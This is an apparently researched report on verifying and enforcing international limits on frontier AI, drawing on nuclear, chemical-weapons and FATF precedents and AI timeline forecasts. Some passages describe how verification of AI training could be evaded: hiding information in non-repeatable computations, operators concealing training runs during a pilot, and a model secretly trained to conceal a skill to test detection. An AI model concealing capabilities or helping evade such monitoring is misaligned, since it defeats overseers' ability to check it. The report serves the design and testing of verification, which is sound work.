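The design prevents only the secret export of a forbidden computation's results through the cables, not the computation itself, so guards or cameras would have to make sure that nobody walked out with a disk. Repeating an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same answer, which leaves a little room to hide information. Still, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

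The secure facility could be a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* combines such a facility with purpose-built checking hardware at ordinary data centres. It finds verification less promising for AI in mobile military devices, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles. A military might accept a device that confirms no forbidden training took place in its data centres, but is unlikely to accept one on its drones. However, exempting military data centres from an agreement would give governments an obvious place to do forbidden training.

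### A pilot that could settle the question

Most of these methods have worked in a simulation, on paper or with a cooperative operator. Chinese and Western researchers concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take further research and testing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to. Export controls could provide a start, since the United States could test location checks and inspections on the chips it already restricts (Avellar and Grunewald).

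To be convincing, a pilot would have to include attempts to cheat. The best hosts would be one American and one Chinese data centre, each with several thousand chips. If either government refused, Norway and Singapore, which both signed the September call, could host the first round. Inspectors from both sides would install power meters, network devices and location checks. The operators would do their normal work and, on days unknown to the inspectors, try to hide a training run by any method they liked.

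Thirty hidden runs would be enough for a first verdict. If the true detection rate were only 90%, inspectors would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the rate was higher. The two sides should agree beforehand how many misses and false alarms count as failure. A separate team should receive everything the inspectors see and try to work out the operators' secrets, because no treaty would include a system that leaks model designs, even if it caught every cheat.

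That exercise would cover only declared sites. To test whether hidden sites can be found, a host government could set up clusters of 0.5, 2, 5 and 10 MW and invite other states to look for them. The results would replace the current guess of about 10 MW with a measured detection limit. To test whether hidden capabilities can be found, a developer could secretly train a model to have a harmless skill and conceal it, and several institutes could then look for the skill. To test evaluators inside a company, its managers could have staff skip a required check and see how long the evaluators took to notice.

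The pilot could also teach evaders, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could serve as a guide for them. The participants could publish how many runs the inspectors caught, which other governments would need to know before signing anything, but keep secret exactly how the other runs escaped detection.

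## Can rules be enforced on states that refuse them?

If inspectors caught an American or Chinese developer conducting a forbidden training run, and their agency reported it to the Security Council, as the IAEA does with nuclear breaches, the accused government could veto any penalty. It could also have avoided the inspection by never joining the treaty, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

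The General Assembly offers a partial way round the veto. Under a 1950 procedure, it can meet in emergency session when the Council is deadlocked, and since 2022 it has normally debated each veto. But it can only make recommendations. In March 2022, 141 states voted there to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting.

### North Korea, Iran and Syria

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Their samples suggested several rounds of separation, so the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

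A deal with the United States achieved more. In 1994 North Korea suspended plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, and inspectors watched the idle plants for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It claimed one day's notice was enough, because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before that was due to take effect. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council again, but the Council adopted no resolution on the matter for more than three years. In July 2006, after North Korea had test-fired missiles, the Council told states to block missile-related trade with it and urged it to return to the treaty. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested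 a bomb that October. China and Russia voted for the sanctions, but North Korea carried out five more tests.

Iran's case lasted longer. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after an exile group exposed an undeclared enrichment plant, and reported the country to the Security Council in early 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Russia and China voted for these sanctions too. In 2015 Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment and closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

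The negotiators of that deal got round the veto with a mechanism called "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions returning, though it could veto continued relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the deal's limits. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

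Russia and China say the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was illegal, and they have blocked the sanctions' enforcement. They rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor compliance, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The sanctions committee has no chair and can't work. Russia had ended 14 years of expert monitoring of North Korea with a similar veto in March 2024. France, Germany, Britain and the United States might now monitor the Iranian sanctions themselves, as The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) suggests. Snapback solved the problem of voting for a penalty, but unwilling powers can still refuse to help apply it.

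Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" for a bomb. On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

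According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council three times. It did so in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to act. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but ended the inspections that kept track of its uranium.

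Inspectors achieved the most in Syria. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb the country. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during a civil war.

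But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces later attacked with chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, held the government responsible. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions, and Russia also vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. No country has a veto in the OPCW, so its members could vote in 2018 to let their own inspectors name the culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The search for the remaining weapons made real progress only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

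Inspectors found much of what the governments of North Korea, Iran and Syria were hiding. The UN Security Council acted when its permanent members agreed, as they did on North Korea and Iran in 2006 and on Syria in 2013, and stopped when one of them decided to protect the accused government. The United States and China can veto action against themselves, so they would not need a protector as those three countries did.

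### What a list without legal force can do

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council issued a binding order for every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Eight years later, only about 20 countries had strong laws against it. In February 2010, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began publishing its current lists of countries with weak controls, and within about six years more than 100 countries had such laws.

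In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse compared countries on the FATF's lists with unlisted ones over five years. Almost all the listed countries adopted a strong law, against about a quarter of the others. This is partly because a listed country usually has to pass a law, among other things, to get off the list. But the listed countries started further behind, and they overtook richer states that faced no such pressure. Many of them moved faster than Germany and Brazil, which the FATF had not listed.

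Banks seem to have done much of the persuading. When payments became slower and more expensive, they lobbied their own governments for stricter rules. Countries that relied most on cross-border banking changed fastest. Turkey, a member of the FATF, had already been listed but acted only when the FATF threatened to suspend it.

Economists disagree about how much money a listing costs a country. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared each country's capital inflows around its listing with their usual level, and used a statistical method to choose which other influences to control for, such as interest rates and credit ratings. Inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP.

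*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller effect in data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which is about 0.6% to 0.8% of annual GDP for the main types. Because banks may have reacted to earlier warnings, the paper also tested for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of the missing money may have moved to informal channels or cryptocurrencies, which the data don't cover.

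Other estimates are close to zero. Morse found that foreign bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15%, but her sample included only ten of them. In a sample with 47 listed countries, the fall is small and not statistically significant. Banks consult many other lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, so they may not need the FATF's list. Listing has a much clearer effect on laws than on flows of money, perhaps because governments change their laws for fear of losing investment, whether or not they would lose it.

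Powerful economies have less to fear from grey-listing. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that it reduced banking inflows by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries but by 0.9% in advanced ones. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample, partly because of its size, so their average can't be used to predict the effect on China. Iran and North Korea remain on the black list, perhaps because they have little banking business left to lose. Even after the FATF removed a country from the grey list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, which weakens the incentive to reform.

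An AI standards body that published similar lists could probably get many smaller countries to pass AI laws within five years. It would have much less effect on the two countries whose laws matter most for frontier AI.

### Other levers, tested on AI

The levers that people propose for AI differ in whom they could bind:

| Lever | Smaller states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Strong, since most import all their advanced chips | Very weak, since it controls key parts of the supply chain | Moderate, and weaker as China makes more of its own chips |
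| Market access | Strong for states that export AI | Moderate for products, very weak for internal models | Weak, given its large home market and downloadable models |
| Shared benefits | Strong for states that lack AI | Weak | Weak |
| Company liability | Strong where developers need foreign customers | Moderate, through companies' foreign business | Weak |
| Mutual threats | Few states could make them | Strong but dangerous | Strong but dangerous |

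*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", proposes that member countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and together deny chips to countries that stay out. A country without chip factories would have little choice but to join, unless it could get chips from China or smugglers.

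The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers still release models close to the best American ones. The restrictions have made training harder for them, and have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. No other country could restrict the United States' chip supply even that much. Even the most advanced chipmaking machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands use light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

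Foreign governments have more power over American companies because they can restrict access to their markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back four weeks later with an age check and more privacy controls. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the model and run it themselves.

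The United States can also retaliate. Canada scrapped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that wants to keep an unsafe American model out of its market has to weigh the risk to its car exports.

Benefits work best on states that lack them, as North Korea's eight-year freeze shows. The United States and China already have frontier models, and each offers AI technology or training to other countries, so a state that lost one supplier could try the other. The supplier must also be able to withdraw the benefit. A country will feel the loss of new chips or a cloud service, but a model on its own computers will keep working.

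Countries can hold a foreign company liable without its government's help, provided that the company does business in their territory. American and British authorities fined the bank Standard Chartered $1.1 billion for failures on money laundering and sanctions. An even better precedent is the international rules on oil spills, which require a large tanker to have proof of insurance to enter a member country's port, even if the country where it is registered never joined. Governments could require proof of insurance from any AI developer that sells in their territory.

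Without that insurance, a court in Canberra could order OpenAI to pay for a break-in, but an American court would have to help collect the money in California. Congress can forbid American courts to do so, as it did in 2010 for some foreign libel judgments. No insurer could cover a catastrophe, and a military laboratory has no customers, so it can't be threatened with losing them.

Mutual threats don't require a treaty or a market. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. The idea is that neither power would dare to rush for superintelligence on its own if the other could sabotage its data centres. This is the only lever on the list that either country could use to stop a secret military programme in the other, but that country would first have to find the programme and judge correctly that the project was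 close to something dangerous. Israel and the United States bombed a country that had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. A milder cyberattack might only delay the project.

### Must the United States and China agree first?

Boudreaux and colleagues think wide agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers understand its dangers in the same way. Their evidence comes from two attempts to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead and refused it. The NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

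China could read a cap on AI training in the same way if the cap left American companies ahead. The Security Council's record also supports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument, since every serious penalty on North Korea, Iran or Syria started with agreement among the permanent members. The history of the FATF supports it too, because the United States helped to create that body and governments fear the FATF's lists largely because banks everywhere need dollars. A coalition without Washington or Beijing would have no comparable leverage.

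Supporters of a coalition reply that it could make staying out expensive. The EU tried this on China and the United States in 2012, when it began charging foreign airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines from taking part. Within a year the EU had suspended the charge on long-haul flights. But the threat to bring it back remained, and in 2016 members of the UN's aviation agency, including the United States and China, agreed on a weaker global scheme.

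A coalition on AI could expect a similar result. It could make companies accept tests on the models they sell, and it might push both governments into talks. It could not make either government limit what its laboratories train at home. Each would accept such a limit only in return for the other's restraint, and would keep to it because the other could abandon it too. The Cold War treaties relied on the same threat of withdrawal. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking one of them, a treaty on medium-range missiles. It failed to bring Russia back into compliance and left the treaty in 2019.

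A state can punish a cheat by leaving the agreement, but the threat works only if that state can still catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, so inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly. If they detected it within a few weeks, the honest side could resume training before it had lost much ground, but if they took a year, the cheat might have a lead that no penalty could undo.

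## Start with a light body or a strong one?

An inspectorate able to catch cheating within weeks would take years to set up, and the United States and China might never agree to it. The UN set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue much faster, but neither can require anyone to do anything. A sceptical government loses little by allowing such bodies, but it will fight hard over the wording of a treaty that lets inspectors into its laboratories.

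Most people who want a strong body eventually accept that a light one is easier to get. They disagree about whether the light one makes the strong one more likely or takes its place.

### How the advisory body's estimates have held up

In its interim report of 21 December 2023, the UN AI Advisory Body estimated that scientific assessment and regular international meetings would each take 6 to 12 months to set up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a little over 30 months after the interim report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met that month. The Panel's fuller report is due in 2027, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*.

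Most of the delay was political. Governments took 20 months to agree on the terms of both bodies, which they did in August 2025. The panel published its first report ten months after that vote, so the estimate was about right for setting up the panel but left out the time governments need to agree.

The UN AI Advisory Body estimated that monitoring and verification would take more than 36 months to build. Those 36 months end on 21 December 2026, and governments have not started negotiating a verification body. The estimate could still be right, since it was a minimum and makes most sense if counted from when states decide to act. But if verification needed two months of politics for every month of building, as the panel did, three years of building would mean nine years in all. That ratio comes from only one case, though the history of chemical weapons inspection suggests an even higher one.

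### How long earlier institutions took

| Institution | First step | In operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | G7 summit, July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | First session, November 1988 | First assessment, August 1990 | 21 months |
| Climate treaty | Negotiations begin, February 1991 | In force, March 1994 | 3 years |
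| IAEA | US proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva working group, 1980 | In force, April 1997 | 17 years |

The quickest of these required governments to agree on the least. The FATF's founders were mostly rich countries that already regulated their banks. Its recommendations had no legal force, and it did not name uncooperative countries until 2000. Governments signed the climate treaty in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, only four years after the IPCC began work, but the treaty set no binding limit on any country's emissions.

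The IAEA was set up by treaty in less than four years, but it could inspect very little at first. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that the nuclear powers give uranium to an agency that would share it out for peaceful use, and most countries expected to gain from this. The agency's board did not adopt inspection rules until 1961, and inspections of all the nuclear material in a country had to wait until the NPT took effect in 1970. Counted to that date, serious nuclear inspection took more than 16 years, about as long as the chemical weapons treaty.

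Inspection also held up the chemical weapons talks. The United States proposed in 1984 that inspectors could go anywhere at short notice, but the Soviet Union did not accept mandatory challenge inspections until 1987. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, after 13 years of negotiation. It took effect in April 1997, after four years of preparation and 65 ratifications. The deadlock ended because relations between Washington and Moscow improved and the Cold War ended, not because of a new instrument.

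### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. They checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a Security Council resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go wherever they wanted. They uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting, in buildings they previously had no right to enter. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

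Iraq had enriched uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it was inefficient. Few outsiders were looking for it. An AI inspectorate could miss a cheat in the same way if it assumed that cheats would train models the way leading companies do.

The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1993 the agency started work on broader reforms, which it hoped to finish in two years. Member states argued over how much more they would have to reveal, and the board approved the resulting Additional Protocol only in May 1997. Each country can still choose whether to accept it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

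People who want to start small can point out that governments made an existing agency much stronger in six years. But that agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and agreements with more than a hundred countries. The UN's scientific panel has none of these, so the Iraq case is better evidence for starting with a weak inspectorate than for starting with a panel. The reform also depended on a scandal that came to light only because Iraq had lost a war fought for other reasons.

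### Whether light bodies lead to strong ones

According to the UN AI Advisory Body, governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy, and the panel could evolve as the risks grow. The best support for this comes from the ozone treaties. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised little more than research and exchange of data. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production of the main chemicals responsible. They could act quickly on the discovery because the Vienna convention had given them a forum and a common body of evidence.

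But the ozone negotiators had an unusually easy problem. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but none has a safer product that does the same job.

The history of biological weapons supports the opposite view. Around 1970 governments were discussing a ban on chemical and biological weapons together, and decided to deal with the biological ones first because they seemed easier. The resulting convention, signed in 1972, did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments later spent six years negotiating a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The convention still has no inspectorate, while the chemical weapons treaty, which took two decades longer to agree,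 has one.

The comparison between the biological and chemical weapons treaties is imperfect because biology is harder to inspect. A laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a few cells and destroy it before inspectors arrive, so perhaps no government would have accepted effective inspections in 1972. An AI agency would face a similar problem, because a copied model is more like a culture than a tank of nerve gas.

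For AI, the evidence is only a few months old. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, warn of a "hollowness risk" in new mechanisms such as the UN panel. So far, the panel and the Dialogue have not ended demand for a stronger body. Eleven weeks after the Geneva meeting, on the day the panel published its first brief, 20 countries called for exploring a new institution. The breach at Hugging Face probably did more to prompt that call than either body.

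If a light body takes the place of a stronger one, the reason may be more mundane than the critics suggest, simply that officials are short of time. A small foreign ministry might have one official who understands AI, and that person already has the Dialogue, China's new organisation and several summits to attend. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and guidelines and found that people rarely test whether they work. The panel also warned that the opportunity for effective global governance might not last long.

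### When to begin

If a body takes four years to build, governments must begin it four years before they need it:

latest starting date = date needed − time to build

The IAEA's statute took roughly four years, slightly more than the advisory body's minimum for verification. It is much harder to estimate when a stronger body would be needed.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" very early, in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress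 about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

Less than a year earlier, at the end of December 2025, the same group's updated model had put superintelligence much later, in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The table also includes an assumed date of 2050 for people who think the danger is even further away.

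| Forecast | Date needed | Latest start if building takes 4 years | Latest start if it takes 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2023 | End of 2010 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 2034 | 2030 | 2017 |
| Assumed later date | 2050 | 2046 | 2033 |

Under the November forecast, governments should have begun talks in the month the interim report came out. Under the older forecast, they could wait until 2030, but only if the talks go as smoothly as the IAEA's did. If the talks seem likely to go like those on chemical weapons, governments should start by 2033, even if the danger is as far away as 2050.

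The group's two forecasts measure slightly different things, and neither predicts when inspectors would be needed. Such forecasts can also move by several years within one year. As late as August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven acceleration that the group now thinks has happened. Governments that wait for the forecasts to settle could miss the starting date.

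Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is slightly more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks a good plan must work either way.

Suppose negotiations began in January 2027 and a verification body was ready in January 2031. It would be about three years early if the 2034 forecast is right, and about 19 years early if the danger comes only in 2050. At roughly €150 million a year, about what the IAEA spends on verification, 19 idle years would cost about €2.9 billion. That is cheap insurance, although an inspectorate designed around the chips of 2027 might be watching the wrong things by 2050.

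If the November forecast is right, a treaty organisation would be three years late. Only measures that take less than a year could help in time, such as shared standards on the FATF's timetable or direct checks between the United States and China. The case for starting with a strong body is therefore most persuasive to people who expect the danger in the 2030s.

Governments can also change the date by which a stronger body is needed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. On their current forecast, a four-year treaty process that began in January 2027 would need a pause of about three years.

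### Agreeing on powers in advance

Governments could shorten the wait by negotiating strong powers now and leaving them dormant until an agreed trigger is met. The powers could then take effect unless states voted to stop them, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. This would let governments settle their disagreements before an emergency.

Early political agreement on a strong body would remove only part of the delay in setting one up. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could have saved the 13 years of negotiation, but governments would still have needed the four years they spent ratifying the treaty and training inspectors. An AI inspectorate would also need checks built into chips, which could take years to develop. But once an inspectorate exists, it can move fast. In 2013, chemical weapons inspectors reached Damascus four days after the Security Council endorsed the plan to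 disarm Syria.

The closest precedent for dormant powers is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its preparatory organisation still built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty's right to on-site inspections has been dormant for 30 years, because it depends on ratification by the states that most want to avoid being inspected. An AI treaty could copy the monitoring network and require fewer ratifications, though without the United States and China there would be little frontier AI to inspect.

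A framework treaty requires less of states at the start. They agree on aims, regular meetings and a way to add protocols, and leave binding limits for later. The UN AI Advisory Body suggested something similar for AI training data, where governments could develop arrangements one at a time as protocols to a framework of principles. The ozone convention led to a strong protocol within 30 months. The climate treaty led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect in 2005 without the United States and set no emission limits for China. A framework gives governments a place to negotiate limits, but they still have to be willing to accept them.

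### Inside the UN or outside it

Starting outside the UN is usually faster. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on landmines, and 14 months later 122 countries signed a treaty, with the UN Secretary-General as its depositary. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The FATF also began outside the UN, as a G7 project, and in 2005 the Security Council urged every state to follow its recommendations. Rules written by a small group of countries can therefore gain UN backing later.

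At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a US-led AI coalition, and Canada supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The G7 doesn't include China, and Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes led by the US and China could split technical standards.

The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, the European Union and the African Union. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States in December 2026. The UK government announced the plan in November 2025 in *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, which did not sound much like a project to control AI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that when a peer compared AI with atomic energy in the House of Lords in June 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra favoured working through existing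 forums and being "agile and nimble".

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has been more ambitious. He told the General Assembly in September that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported.

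On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the compact would keep humans in control of AI systems and require developers to disclose risks and report incidents. Independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The plan resembles Robert Trager's standards body, but without the trade penalties.

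The G20 is an awkward place for Britain to start seeking rules against loss of control. In early September its members, including China and Russia, backed US-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones and "demonstrated harms" over hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). One official with knowledge of the talks suggested something close to a "coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. Britain will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks.

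The 2008 precedent also makes the G20 look faster than it was. Its leaders first met in November 2008 and created the Financial Stability Board the following April, but they were acting during a crisis that was already costing them money. The board also took over from a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. The AI safety institutes could serve as a similar starting point for an AI body, since they already have staff who test models.

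Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the Manchester summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher may exist by then. Britain could bring in the countries outside the G20 before the summit, at the UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which could discuss a draft.
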